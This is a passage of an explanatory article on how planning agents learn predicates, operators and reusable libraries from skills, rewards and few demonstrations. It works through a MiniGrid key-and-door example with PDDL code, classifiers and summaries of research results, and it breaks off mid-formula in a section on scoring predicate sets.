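# Learning reusable abstractions from few examples without hand-written predicates

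## What predicates, operators and libraries are

In artificial intelligence, an abstraction is a description of states or actions that keeps what a family of tasks needs and drops other detail. For example, "the door is open" covers many arrangements of hinges, furniture and robot arms whose differences don't matter to an agent that has to get through. Agents that plan depend on abstractions because searching through every position and small movement takes too long on all but the shortest tasks. Engineers have usually written abstractions by hand, but researchers are now trying to have agents learn them from a few recorded solutions, their own attempts or examples in a language model's prompt, and store them for later tasks.

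### A key and a door

MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. In one task, an agent must pick up a key and use it to open a locked door. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official page for the task, lists the relevant actions as turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens a door directly ahead. Each tile holds at most one object, and the agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway, according to the rules in *BabyAI* (2018). In the full task, the agent must then reach a green goal square. The example here ends earlier, when the door opens, as in Farama Foundation's *Unlock*.

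Here is a raw state for a room two tiles wide and three tiles high. Positions are written as (column, row), and row numbers increase downwards, which is south.

```
state = {
  "agent":       {"at": (1, 1), "facing": "east"},
  "carrying":    [],
  "yellow-key":  {"at": (1, 3), "colour": "yellow"},
  "yellow-door": {"at": (3, 2), "colour": "yellow", "status": 2},
  "walls":       [(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), ...]
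}
```

The door's status follows MiniGrid's own code: 0 for open, 1 for closed, 2 for locked.

To decide what to do next, the agent only needs to know whether it holds the key, whether the key fits the door, and whether the door is open. Each of these is a predicate, a true-or-false property of objects or relation between them. An operator is an abstract action, described by the predicates that must hold before it (its preconditions) and those it makes true or false (its effects).

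Planning researchers write both in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined it for a planning competition, and *PDDL-ART* (2026), a recent robotics paper, still calls it "the standard formalism". A PDDL "domain" holds the general rules:

```
(define (domain key-and-door)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types key door)
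  (:predicates (holding ?k - key)
               (fits ?k - key ?d - door)
               (open ?d - door))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?k - key)
    :precondition (not (holding ?k))
    :effect (holding ?k))
  (:action unlock
    :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
    :precondition (and (holding ?k) (fits ?k ?d) (not (open ?d)))
    :effect (open ?d)))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, so the same two operators cover any key and any door. A separate "problem" names the actual objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal:

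```
(define (problem one-door)
  (:domain key-and-door)
  (:objects yellow-key - key  yellow-door - door)
  (:init (fits yellow-key yellow-door))
  (:goal (open yellow-door)))
```

Any fact missing from the `:init` list counts as false, so nobody has to write down that the agent's hand is empty or the door shut. The planner now works with sets of true facts. An operator applies in an abstract state *s* when its preconditions hold there, and the next abstract state is *s*, minus the facts the operator deletes, plus the facts it adds. Everything else stays as it was. From these rules a planner finds two steps:

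```
start                               {fits}
(pick-up yellow-key)                {fits, holding}
(unlock yellow-key yellow-door)     {fits, holding, open}
```

In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote nearly the same pair of operators for a key-and-door game, as a standard for judging the operators their program learned.

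### Connecting predicates to the raw state

To the planner, `holding` is only a name. Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a tutorial, warns that predicates "have no intrinsic meaning" in the language: their role comes entirely from the effects of actions and the facts in the problem file. Something outside PDDL has to look at the raw state and decide whether the agent is in fact holding the key. That something is the classifier. For the grid world three short functions are enough:

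```
def holding(state, key):
    return key in state["carrying"]

def fits(state, key, door):
    return state[key]["colour"] == state[door]["colour"]

def is_open(state, door):
    return state[door]["status"] == 0
```

We get an abstract state from a raw one by running every classifier on every suitable combination of objects and keeping the facts that come out true. For the starting state, this gives {fits}, the same set that the problem file lists.

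Judging whether a predicate holds is harder for a robot than in a grid world. As Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, the command to close the gripper is not enough to tell whether the robot is holding a book. A classifier can be wrong even with clean symbolic input. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write classifiers as Python functions. When the raw state recorded a door's condition in its name, as "open_door" or "closed_door", the functions made false assumptions, such as that an open door vanishes from the state. When the researchers instead recorded each door as one object with true-or-false entries for closed and locked, the model consistently wrote correct functions. A wrong classifier is hard to spot from the plan alone, because the plan is still valid, but for a world that differs from the real one.

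Operators only describe actions. To carry them out, the agent uses skills, which are low-level behaviours it can already execute, such as walking to the key and grasping it. A similar concept in reinforcement learning is the option, which consists of the states where the behaviour may start, a policy (a rule for choosing actions while it runs) and a condition for stopping. Developers of language-model agents also use "skill" for a written procedure that the model loads into its context, but "skill file" is a clearer name because the procedure is text, not behaviour.

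A world model is the agent's representation of what its actions do. The two PDDL operators make up a small one. A much more detailed one is a Python function that takes a state and the action "forward" and returns a state with the agent one tile further on, unless a wall or shut door is in the way. A neural network can do the same job. Ahmed and colleagues' program uses operators to model actions coarsely and a Python function to model them in detail.

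### Planning on two levels

Two-level planning (many papers say "bilevel") means searching for a plan over operators, then searching for the detailed actions that carry out each step. In the key-and-door room, the upper search returns `pick-up`, then `unlock`. For `pick-up`, the lower search looks for actions after which the `holding` classifier returns true, and finds turn right, forward, pick up. From the resulting state, it finds turn left, forward, toggle for `unlock`.

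With five useful actions, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences of six actions. Splitting the search into two separate searches of three actions each reduces this to 2 × 5³ = 250. A search that remembers which states it has visited would try far fewer sequences in both cases, but the gap widens quickly as tasks get longer.

Sometimes the lower search fails. Suppose the room also has a second yellow key, walled into a corner. The plan "pick up the second key, unlock the door" is just as good on paper as the original, and no sequence of moves will carry it out. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, spell out what a planner should do then. Their setting is a simulated robot, where a skill also needs continuous numbers such as a grasp position, and a learned "sampler" proposes these. For each operator in the abstract plan the planner:

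1. samples numbers for the skill and simulates the result;
2. runs the classifiers on the resulting state and compares the facts with those the abstract plan predicts at that point;
3. moves on if they match, and otherwise samples again, up to a fixed limit;
4. steps back to the previous operator when the limit runs out, and tries new numbers there.

If the planner backtracks past the first operator, it drops the whole abstract plan and gets another from the upper search. In the room with two keys, the next plan uses the key the agent can reach.

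Trying another abstract plan when the first fails matters more in some environments than in others. Silver and colleagues tested a version of their planner that tried only one abstract plan per task. In three of four simulated environments, it solved about as many tasks as the full planner. In the fourth, where the robot assembles contraptions with screws, nails and bolts under physical constraints that the predicates could not express, success fell from 96.8% to 42.8%. For this reason, they require only that an operator work from at least one raw state, with at least one choice of numerical parameters. The stricter requirement that an operator work wherever its preconditions hold is called downward refinability, and abstractions that discard geometry seldom meet it.

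Asking for another plan helps only if the operators allow one that works. If a ball is on the tile in front of the door, every plan made from `pick-up` and `unlock` ends in the same impossible step. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020) builds its experiments around this puzzle. The hand-written domain had no operator that could move the ball out of the way, so the planner found no plan, and the agent had to learn the missing operator by trial and error.

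### Why people write these parts by hand

In PDDL, people write down what Ghallab and colleagues call the "physics" of a domain, with no advice on how to solve problems, and a general-purpose planner finds the plan. This division of labour is useful because people can reuse the rules for new goals. In Quartey's example, a person who has written the rules for carrying a book can ask for the book and the vase without writing anything new. People can also read the rules and check them.

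Engineers must repeat this work for every new domain. For the kind of robot planning that Silver and colleagues study, an engineer must supply the predicates, operators and samplers as well as the skills. Even a toy world takes more work than the two operators above suggest. Sarathy and colleagues' domain for a MiniGrid puzzle has ten predicates and four versions of "go to an object", depending on whether the agent can grasp the object and whether something already stands in front of the agent. Each operator also needs its own hand-coded program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (2022) covers keys and doors in MiniGrid with different predicates, based on which room a key is in. Although neither set of predicates is wrong, a planner built for one could make little use of the other. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) likewise object in *UniDomain* that hand-made domains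 for household robots take significant effort from PDDL experts and tie the robot to the tasks those experts had in mind.

Mistakes are the other cost, and the most instructive one is leaving a predicate out. Delete `holding` from the key-and-door domain. Now `pick-up` has no effect at all, and `unlock` requires only that the key fits and the door is shut. The planner returns a plan of one step:

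```
(unlock yellow-key yellow-door)
```

The agent walks to the door empty-handed and toggles it, but the door stays locked. The planner won't try fetching the key first, because picking up the key changes nothing that the remaining predicates can express. A lower-level search that could try any sequence of actions would eventually find the answer, but it would again have to search sequences of six actions, so the abstraction would not have helped.

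Silver and colleagues observed this step by step with a robot that stacks blocks. They began with only the predicates needed to state goals, `On` and `OnTable`, and the planner proposed stacking blocks that the robot had never picked up. After they added a predicate equivalent to `Holding`, the plans included picking up blocks, but one plan had the robot pick up a block with another on top of it. Adding `NothingAbove` ruled that out, but the planner then proposed holding two blocks at once. Planning succeeded after they added `HandEmpty`. Within a ten-second limit, the planner solved 3.2% of new block-stacking tasks with the goal predicates alone and 98.4% with the learned set. In two harder environments, it solved none with the goal predicates alone.

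A predicate set is therefore complete only for a family of tasks. The domain above works for one door, but with two keys and two doors, the planner may have the agent pick up both keys in a row. A MiniGrid agent cannot do this because it carries one object at a time. The missing predicate is again `HandEmpty`.

### Libraries, reuse and transfer

A library is the stored set of predicates, operators, functions or procedures that an agent carries from one task to the next. After the yellow door example, it might hold `holding`, `fits`, `open`, their classifiers and the two operators. Ye and colleagues built a much larger library, extracting 3,137 operators and 2,875 predicates from 12,393 videos of robots at work. It is so large that their system has to select and merge a relevant part of it before planning.

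Reuse means using an item made for one task to solve another. If the agent next meets a red key and a red door in a room of a different shape, and solves the task with the stored `pick-up` and `unlock`, it has reused them. Transfer means that the agent performs better or more efficiently on new tasks because of what it learned on earlier ones. Reuse does not guarantee transfer, because an agent can call a stored operator in a task it would have solved just as quickly from scratch.

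In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, a program learned to pick up a key in one level and to unlock a door in another, using 41,704 language-model tokens in all. A later level needed both skills, and the program used 1,961 tokens on it, against 44,725 for a copy that started with an empty library. This is transfer in the sense of using fewer tokens, and the saving on that one level exceeded the tokens spent on learning. The token count alone can mislead, though, because in another layout of the same level the program used only 2,528 tokens and failed.

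Sarathy and colleagues show how narrow reuse can be. Their agent learned an operator for moving the ball in one puzzle and reused it in the next, which had a different goal, without further learning. But the behaviour behind the operator consists of moves for particular grid cells, and they note that it could not have worked if the door had been one cell higher or lower.

### Three meanings of "few examples"

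Papers in this field often report learning from few examples, and they count different things.

In some papers, an example is a demonstration, meaning a recorded sequence of states and skills that reaches a goal, such as one complete run from the starting tile to the open door. Silver and colleagues learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations and often get very good results with 50. A planner running on hand-written abstractions produced their recordings.

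Others count trials, meaning the agent's own attempts in the environment, without demonstrations. In the key-and-door task, the agent gets no reward unless it finishes, so early attempts provide little information. For comparison, Sarathy and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning for up to two million episodes. It eventually earned more reward than their planning agent, but it needed far more episodes and learned less that transferred to other puzzles. "Few" trials can therefore mean thousands, when other methods need many more.

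The remaining count is the number of examples in a prompt. A language model uses these examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Ahmed and colleagues' prompt contains three toy PDDL domains, about putting a mug on a table, eating an apple and clearing a window. These show the model what a predicate and an operator should look like and how coarse to make them, but none includes a key or a door. The prompt also contains a short description of the game, which is not counted as an example. There the researchers explain that the agent can pick up a key that it faces, and can open a locked door if it has the key of the same colour.

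## Deriving abstractions from the agent's own skills and rewards

The engineer who wrote `holding`, `fits` and `open` for the key-and-door room already knew what mattered there. An agent has to discover this, and even without a language model it can learn from where its skills work and when it earns reward. Methods that start from skills can give a planner usable predicates from fairly little data, but somebody usually has to supply the skills or recordings of the task. Methods that start from reward need less help but far more trials.

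### When one skill can follow another

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, started from the question that planning has to answer: can the agent run this sequence of skills to the end without getting stuck? They treat skills as options, the formal version that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. Two sets of raw states matter for each skill *o*:

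- the start set I(*o*), which contains every state where the agent can run the skill;
- the end set E(*o*), which contains every state the agent might be in after running the skill from anywhere in I(*o*).

They define a symbol as a name for a set of raw states together with a test for membership in that set, in other words, a predicate with no variables plus its classifier.

Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z. It can be certain of running skill *a* only if all of Z lies inside I(*a*), the set of states where *a* can start. Let Z₁ be the set of states the agent might be in after running *a*. It can be certain of running *b* next only if Z₁ lies inside I(*b*), and the same test applies to each later skill. Konidaris and colleagues prove that an agent that can name every start set and compute Z₁, Z₂ and so on can determine whether it is certain to complete any given sequence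 of its skills, however long. Any other correct test would have to check the same conditions, so these symbols are necessary as well as sufficient. The skills therefore determine which concepts the planner needs.

Computing Z₁ can be arbitrarily hard. It becomes easy when skill *a* brings the agent to the same end set, E(*a*), wherever the agent starts, because E(*a*) can then replace Z₁. Skill *b* can follow skill *a* when E(*a*) ⊆ I(*b*).

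The key-and-door room is small enough to check by hand. It has six floor tiles, and the agent can face four ways. While the door is locked there are 44 states: 20 with the key on the floor, where it blocks one tile, and 24 with the key in the agent's hand. Give the agent four skills:

| Skill | Start set | End set |
|---|---|---|
| go to key | key on the floor (20 states) | facing the key (2) |
| pick up | facing the key (2) | key in hand, facing the tile where it lay (2) |
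| go to door | any state with the door locked (44) | facing the door, key in hand or on the floor (2) |
| unlock | facing the door, key in hand (1) | door open (1) |

The end set of `go to key` lies inside the start set of `pick up`, and the end set of `pick up` lies inside the start set of `go to door`. However, `go to door` can end in two states, and `unlock` can start from only one of them. These sets overlap, but that isn't enough to continue the chain, because the agent might arrive at the door without the key.

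We can fix this by splitting `go to door` according to where it starts. The version that starts with the key in hand has 24 start states and a single end state, which is the state where `unlock` can start. The skill "walk through the door you are facing" also leads to different rooms from different places, so Konidaris and colleagues split it into a separate skill for each door. The agent then draws an arrow from each skill to every skill that can follow it, and a plan is a path along these arrows, such as go to key, pick up, go to door with key, unlock. The agent needs raw states to draw the arrows, but after that it can plan on the graph alone.

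Splitting the skill also recovers `holding`, the predicate whose absence spoiled the hand-written domain. Nobody can omit it here, because the start set of `unlock` contains only a state where the agent has the key.

### From a graph to PDDL

The graph works only if each skill settles everything about the world that matters later. Most skills change a few variables and leave the rest alone. Konidaris and colleagues call the list of variables that a skill changes its mask, and use it to compute where the agent can be after running *o* from a set X:

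```
Image(X, o) = E(o) ∩ Remainder(X, o)
```

The remainder is X with every restriction on the masked variables dropped. For example, going to the door changes only the agent's position and direction, so if X is "key in hand, facing the tile where it lay", the remainder is "key in hand". Intersecting this with "facing the door" gives "key in hand, facing the door". With masks, the skill doesn't need to be split. Variables that always change together form a group with its own symbols, and the whole description translates into PDDL preconditions and effects. The number of symbols can grow exponentially when the groups depend on each other, so the translation suits problems where skills change a few independent things.

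They tried this in the Playroom, a simulated room where an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among buttons, a bell, a ball, a light switch and a monkey. The state consists of 33 continuous numbers, and the agent has 20 skills. The translation produced 20 symbols. Making the monkey cry out takes a plan of 13 skills. An off-the-shelf planner found this plan in 2.77 milliseconds, while a simple search that worked with the sets directly took 3.15 seconds.

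Those times depend on classifiers that the researchers wrote by hand. When they instead trained classifiers on 5,000 positive and negative examples for each start and end set, a number they chose arbitrarily, the result was unsuitable for planning because a tiny error in one variable can make the planner reject a plan that works. For example, the agent can press the green button when its hand is within 0.05 units of it, but the learned rule put the limit on one side at about 0.046. A hand that stops 0.048 units away on that side can press the button but is outside the learned start set, so the subset test fails.

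For this reason, Konidaris and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with probabilities. A start set becomes a classifier that returns the probability that the skill can run, and an end set becomes a distribution over states. The probability that the agent can complete a plan is the product of the probabilities at each step. Small errors lower this probability instead of ruling the plan out, but they compound, so a plan of thirteen steps at 95% each has about a 51% chance of success. Using this method, a physical robot learned symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One symbol represented an open cupboard door, which the robot needed to decide whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

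### Symbols that survive a change of task

A symbol learned this way is a set of states, or a distribution over states, in one particular environment. If someone moves the door, the agent has to learn the symbol again. In *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022) call this "fatally impractical" for agents with many complex tasks. In *Learning Portable Representations*, the same researchers had earlier described states relative to the agent. This let symbols carry over to new environments but gave no way to generalise from one object to another.

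Their later method assumes that the agent can tell objects apart, without knowing what they are. The agent first learns a separate symbol for each object, as before, then compares what its skills do to each object. In their example, the agent has one skill, opening doors, and its world contains two doors and a block. The skill has the same effect on both doors and none on the block, so the agent merges the doors into one type and replaces `open1` and `open2` with a single predicate that takes any door as its argument. In a block-stacking world with three blocks, merging reduced 30 operators to 6.

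In a crafting game with 23 objects, 20 episodes of random behaviour gave the agent enough data to find a 15-step plan for making a gold arrow. With so little data, though, the agent put some materials into a type of their own only because it had never happened to craft anything with them.

James and colleagues tested transfer on five Minecraft tasks in which objects and doors changed places. The agent saw objects as images and kept every operator from earlier tasks. Over 80 runs with the tasks in random order, it had to learn fewer new operators with each task and needed fewer skill executions to learn a working model. The improvement levelled off because the agent still explored at random until it had found every location that mattered in the new map. Locations do not transfer, and neither does the knowledge of which object is which. Where one particular key opens one particular door, the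 agent ties the operator to that object's position in the list of objects, so it must work out the link again in each new task. A person could write a single `fits` predicate in terms of colour that covers every key.

### Recordings instead of skills

All of this assumes that the agent already has its skills. In *From Reals to Logic and Back*, Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start instead from recordings of robot movement with no skills or predicates marked in them. They look for regions that the solutions have in common, scoring each by the fraction of recorded solutions that pass through it divided by its volume, so a small region that every solution visits scores highest.

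This finds nothing useful in room coordinates when objects move, because the gripper closes somewhere different each time. Shah and colleagues therefore measure relative positions between pairs of objects. The gripper arrives at nearly the same place relative to the can in every successful grasp, and that region becomes a predicate close in meaning to "holding". The program then rewrites each recording as a sequence of abstract states and groups the transitions that change the same predicates. Each group becomes an operator whose preconditions are the facts that were true before every transition in the group, with some irrelevant facts pruned.

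Their abstract promises learning from "just a handful of robot trajectories". The experiments used 50 recordings for building with wooden planks, 50 for packing cans and 500 for serving tables in a café. About half were random movements that reached no goal. The researchers also trained on part of the data, and tested on tasks with at least three times as many objects as any training task:

| Task | Full set | Success with 20% | With 40% | With all |
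|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 500 recordings | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Planks | 50 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Packing | 50 | 10% | 92% | 90% |

Ten recordings were too few for either of the smaller tasks, and twenty were nearly enough. The text gives 100% for packing as well, but the tables give 90% here and 96% in a larger test. For the planks, the method also worked on a different robot. The training recordings show only a gripper without an arm, and a two-armed industrial robot then solved all the test tasks. Its gripper has a similar shape, so the learned relations between gripper and plank still held. The method also needs the exact position and type of every object, and it assumes that nothing happens by chance.

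In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025) likewise learn symbols from demonstrations of whole tasks. They then use the symbols to split the demonstrations into pieces, from which the robot learns its skills.

An agent can also learn skills through practice instead of being given them. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connects the procedure of Konidaris and colleagues to an agent that sets its own goals and learns skills for reaching them. Konidaris (2015) had already argued in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that new skills create a need for new symbols. He proposed that the agent learn skills, build symbols for them, learn higher-level skills over those symbols, and repeat. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) keeps the skills fixed but uses a foundation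 model, a large model trained on general data, to propose the predicates.

### Discovering options by trial

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has to find its own options. Researchers have mainly tried four kinds of signal.

The oldest signal is the bottleneck, a state that many successful paths share. In a building, this is typically a doorway. The agent looks for states that appear in successful attempts but rarely in failed ones, makes such a state a subgoal, and trains an option to reach it. Shah and colleagues' measure generalises this idea. The weakness of the bottleneck approach in reinforcement learning is that the agent must succeed several times before it can identify these states.

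Option-critic methods learn options without subgoals. They jointly train each option's policy, its stopping condition and the policy that chooses between options, adjusting all the parameters to raise expected reward. An option becomes more likely to stop in states where choosing again has a higher estimated value than continuing. This rule does not favour options that are useful in other tasks, and training often collapses, leaving options that last a single step or one option that performs the whole task.

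An agent can use the graph Laplacian to derive options without a reward. The graph has a node for each state and an edge between states that are one move apart. If A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of each state's number of neighbours, the Laplacian is L = D − A. Each eigenvector of L assigns a number to every state, and the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly across the graph. For two rooms joined by a doorway, the slowest-changing of these is positive in one room and negative in the other. The agent trains one option to move towards states with high values and another to move towards states with low values, so the options cross between the rooms. But the agent must first have visited enough of both rooms to build the graph.

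Diversity objectives reward an agent for having skills that can be told apart. The agent draws a skill number *z* at random and acts, while a second network guesses *z* from the states it visits. The reward is log q(*z* | *s*) − log p(*z*), where q is the network's guess and p the original chance of drawing *z*. It is high when the skill leaves a recognisable trace. A closely related quantity is empowerment, for which Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, give the standard formula:

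```
Emp(s) = max over p(a₁…a_T) of I(a₁…a_T ; s_T | s₀ = s)
```

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the agent's actions reveal about its state *T* steps later. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *T* steps. An agent facing the locked door without the key can reach three states in one step: turned left, turned right and unchanged. With the key it can also open the door, so its empowerment rises from log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Holding the key therefore has a higher value under this measure, even before the agent has earned any reward.

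Diversity alone guarantees much less. Four skills that walk to the four corners of a room are easy to tell apart, but none of them touches the key. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, object that diversity-based algorithms overlook the natural variables of a problem, such as the state of one object. The resulting skills don't control any one variable and can cause side effects in later tasks. In Konidaris and colleagues' terms, such skills have large masks, which makes them a poor basis for predicates.

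### Merging states that behave alike

The other half of abstraction in reinforcement learning concerns states. Two states are bisimilar if an agent that cares only about reward would never have reason to distinguish them. Formally, we divide the states into groups so that any two states *s* and *t* in the same group satisfy, for every action *a* and every group C:

```
R(s, a) = R(t, a)
Σ P(s' | s, a) = Σ P(s' | t, a)      (both sums over all s' in C)
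```

The first line requires equal rewards, and the second requires equal chances of landing in each group, though not in each individual state. An agent can plan over the groups without loss.

With MiniGrid's ordinary actions, bisimulation compresses the key-and-door room very little. Two states at different numbers of moves from the reward can never merge, since the same actions would earn the reward from one and not from the other. If we use the four skills as the actions, and ignore how many moves each takes, the 44 locked states fall into just four groups:

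- key on the floor, agent not facing it (18 states);
- agent facing the key (2);
- key in hand, agent not facing the door (23);
- key in hand, agent facing the door (1).

These are the distinctions a person would write down. They come from the skills as much as from the reward, and a different reward changes them. If the agent is rewarded for picking up the key, the state of the door no longer matters, so the abstraction treats open and locked doors as the same and is of no use when the next task is to open the door.

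Exact equality is too much to ask of rewards and probabilities that an agent has estimated from experience. Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions*, allow a tolerance. An abstract state, in their account, is a distribution over raw states. If every raw state *s* in it has rewards within ε_R of the abstract state's, and transition probabilities that differ by at most ε_T in total, then for any policy the value of taking a skill from *s* is close to the value that the abstraction gives:

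```
|Q(s, a) − Q(s̄, a)| ≤ (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_T) / (1 − γ)
```

Here s̄ is the abstract state, V_max is the largest possible value, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With γ = 0.95, no error in the rewards and an error of 0.01 in the transitions, the value can be off by up to 19% of V_max.

One way to build the abstraction, based on the bound, is to start with coarse groups and split any group that breaks the tolerance. Ahmetoglu and colleagues first group states by which skills can start there. In their example, an agent steps left or right along a chain of positions and sees each position as an image of a handwritten digit. The first grouping gives three groups, presumably because each end of the chain allows only one direction and the middle positions allow both. The middle positions lead to different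 places, and repeated splitting recovers the six real positions.

Probabilities also solve the problem with `go to door`. The subset test failed because the agent might arrive without the key, but the new model records the probability of each outcome. For high-dimensional images, the researchers first train a neural network to compress what the agent sees, under conditions meant to preserve whatever affects future states. One condition is that the agent's action can be inferred as well from the compressed images as from the originals. They applied the method to a visual maze of five rooms, and a version with masks to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its scarce rewards. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for navigation tasks, again starting from options that the agent already had.

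### Why reward teaches slowly and locally

An agent that has neither skills nor a model cannot learn from reward until it first receives some. In the key-and-door room, an agent choosing at random opens the door in its first six moves about once in 15,625 attempts. Success is more likely in longer episodes and less likely in larger rooms. After the first success, the agent still has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. Options would shorten the search, but an agent that discovers them by reward must first go through the same search. Reward-free signals avoid the wait for a first success, but they also require trials, because the agent has to cover the environment, including parts that no later task will use.

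The options also tend not to transfer beyond the setting where the agent learned them. An option's policy is typically a function from raw states to moves, so it often fails when the layout changes, as with the ball-moving behaviour that Sarathy and colleagues' agent learned for particular grid cells. A Laplacian eigenvector is specific to one graph and changes when a wall moves. Options shaped by reward are also tied to the goal. If the training task rewards only opening the yellow door, nothing in training distinguishes "go to a door" from "go to this door".

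Recent work loosens these ties by describing options in terms that do not depend on coordinates. *Autonomous Option Invention* (2024) presents CHiRP, which builds its own state abstraction and uses it to invent options with symbolic descriptions. Given a new task, CHiRP searches over those descriptions to combine old options into a solution. It targets long sequences of tasks with sparse rewards, where learning each task from scratch is most inefficient. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, an agent that carried a library of predicates and operators from task to task transferred better than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

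GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, asked whether an agent explores more efficiently if it is given a mapping from what it sees to a set of items and their attributes. Their agent plans over changes to an item's attributes instead of single moves, since it is easier to predict that a door will be open than what every pixel will look like on the way there. The agent does not have to discover the items and attributes itself, because the mapping supplies them.

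## Choosing predicates that make planning work, from a few demonstrations

Konidaris and colleagues derived predicates from an agent's skills, without reference to any particular task. If the agent also has demonstrations, it can choose predicates by how quickly they would let a planner solve the demonstrated tasks. Silver and colleagues designed a method that does this, and many later systems reuse parts of it.

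Besides the demonstrations, the agent starts with a fixed set of skills, an exact simulator that gives the result of running each one, and numerical features for every object, such as its position and whether the robot holds it. It also has the predicates needed to state goals. In the key-and-door room the only such predicate is `Open`, and the agent has to find the others. It generates candidates, learns operators for a set of them, scores the set, and keeps adding predicates while the score improves.

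### Generating candidates

The candidates come from a grammar, a short list of rules for building predicates out of simpler ones:

- compare one feature of one object with a constant, as in `key.held ≤ 0.5`;
- negate a predicate;
- put "for all" in front of it, covering either all of its objects or all but one;
- negate the result.

The threshold constants are 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and so on, scaled to the range of each feature in the demonstrations. A threshold at 0.5 has a penalty of 0, one at 0.25 or 0.75 has a penalty of 1, and finer thresholds have higher penalties. Every negation or "for all" adds 1 to a candidate's penalty. The agent lists 200 candidates, lowest penalty first, and leaves out any that matches an earlier one in every recorded state.

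For the key-and-door room, suppose each key has the features `held`, `ahead` and `colour`, and each door has `ahead`, `colour` and `status`. The feature `ahead` is 1 when the agent faces the object and 0 otherwise, and the colours are 0 for red and 1 for yellow. Among the cheap candidates are:

```
Holding(?k)    = not (?k.held ≤ 0.5)
FacingKey(?k)  = not (?k.ahead ≤ 0.5)
FacingDoor(?d) = not (?d.ahead ≤ 0.5)
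Yellow(?k)     = not (?k.colour ≤ 0.5)
```

The feature `ahead` already provides part of the information needed to tell whether the agent faces the key. This grammar could not express that relation from coordinates alone, because it depends on several numbers at once.

The search can also choose a test that no person would write. In one of Silver and colleagues' runs with a block-stacking robot, the predicate that served as `Holding` was "the block's height is not at most 0.875". The test works there because the robot lifts a block well above the table when it picks it up, but it would also count a block at the top of a tall enough tower as held.

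### Learning operators from two demonstrations

Take one demonstration in a room with a yellow key and door, and one in a differently shaped room with a red key and door. The agent uses four skills: `go to key` and `pick up`, which take a key as their argument, `go to door`, which takes a door, and `unlock`, which takes both. Running the classifiers on every recorded state gives these facts:

```
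              yellow room                            red room
start         {Yellow}                               {}
go to key     {Yellow, FacingKey}                    {FacingKey}
pick up       {Yellow, Holding}                      {Holding}
go to door    {Yellow, Holding, FacingDoor}          {Holding, FacingDoor}
unlock        {Yellow, Holding, FacingDoor, Open}    {Holding, FacingDoor, Open}
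```

The agent now groups the eight transitions. Two transitions belong together if they use the same skill and the facts they add and delete match once variables replace the particular objects. Each group becomes one operator. To find the operator's preconditions, the agent takes the facts that were true before each transition in the group, drops any fact about an object that appears in neither the skill's arguments nor the effects, and keeps the facts that all the transitions share.

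| Skill | Adds | Deletes | True before, yellow room | True before, red room | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to key | `FacingKey` | | `Yellow` | | none |
| pick up | `Holding` | `FacingKey` | `Yellow`, `FacingKey` | `FacingKey` | `FacingKey` |
| go to door | `FacingDoor` | | | | none |
| unlock | `Open` | | `Yellow`, `Holding`, `FacingDoor` | `Holding`, `FacingDoor` | `Holding`, `FacingDoor` |

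With only the yellow-room demonstration, `Yellow` would have stayed in three of the four sets of preconditions, and the planner could never have used a red key. The second demonstration removes `Yellow` from those preconditions.

In the row for `go to door`, the agent held the key both times, but the learner drops this fact because the key is not an argument of that skill and nothing about it changes. This is harmless here, but if `unlock` took only the door as its argument, the learner would drop `Holding` from its preconditions too. Silver and colleagues accept this restriction because it keeps operator learning fast and because a new predicate can get around it. The grammar can build "not every key is out of the agent's hand", which the learner keeps because it has no arguments.

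The learned operators reproduce every recorded transition, but they can be wrong about others. Neither demonstration shows the agent walking away from the door, so `go to key` does not delete `FacingDoor`. The planner can therefore propose going to the door, going to the key, picking it up and unlocking the door without returning to it. Two-level planning catches the mistake because the classifier for `FacingDoor` returns false after `go to key`.

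### Scoring a set by planning time

What Silver and colleagues want to minimise is the time the planner takes on new tasks. Measuring it directly would mean training neural-network samplers and searching for detailed actions for every candidate set, which is far too slow. They estimate it from the upper level of planning alone. For each demonstrated task, they run the search over operators with A*, a standard search algorithm, and collect the abstract plans it returns. Then they estimate the chance that each plan would have worked:

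```
p_i = (1 − ε) · ε^|length of abstract plan i − length of demonstration|
```

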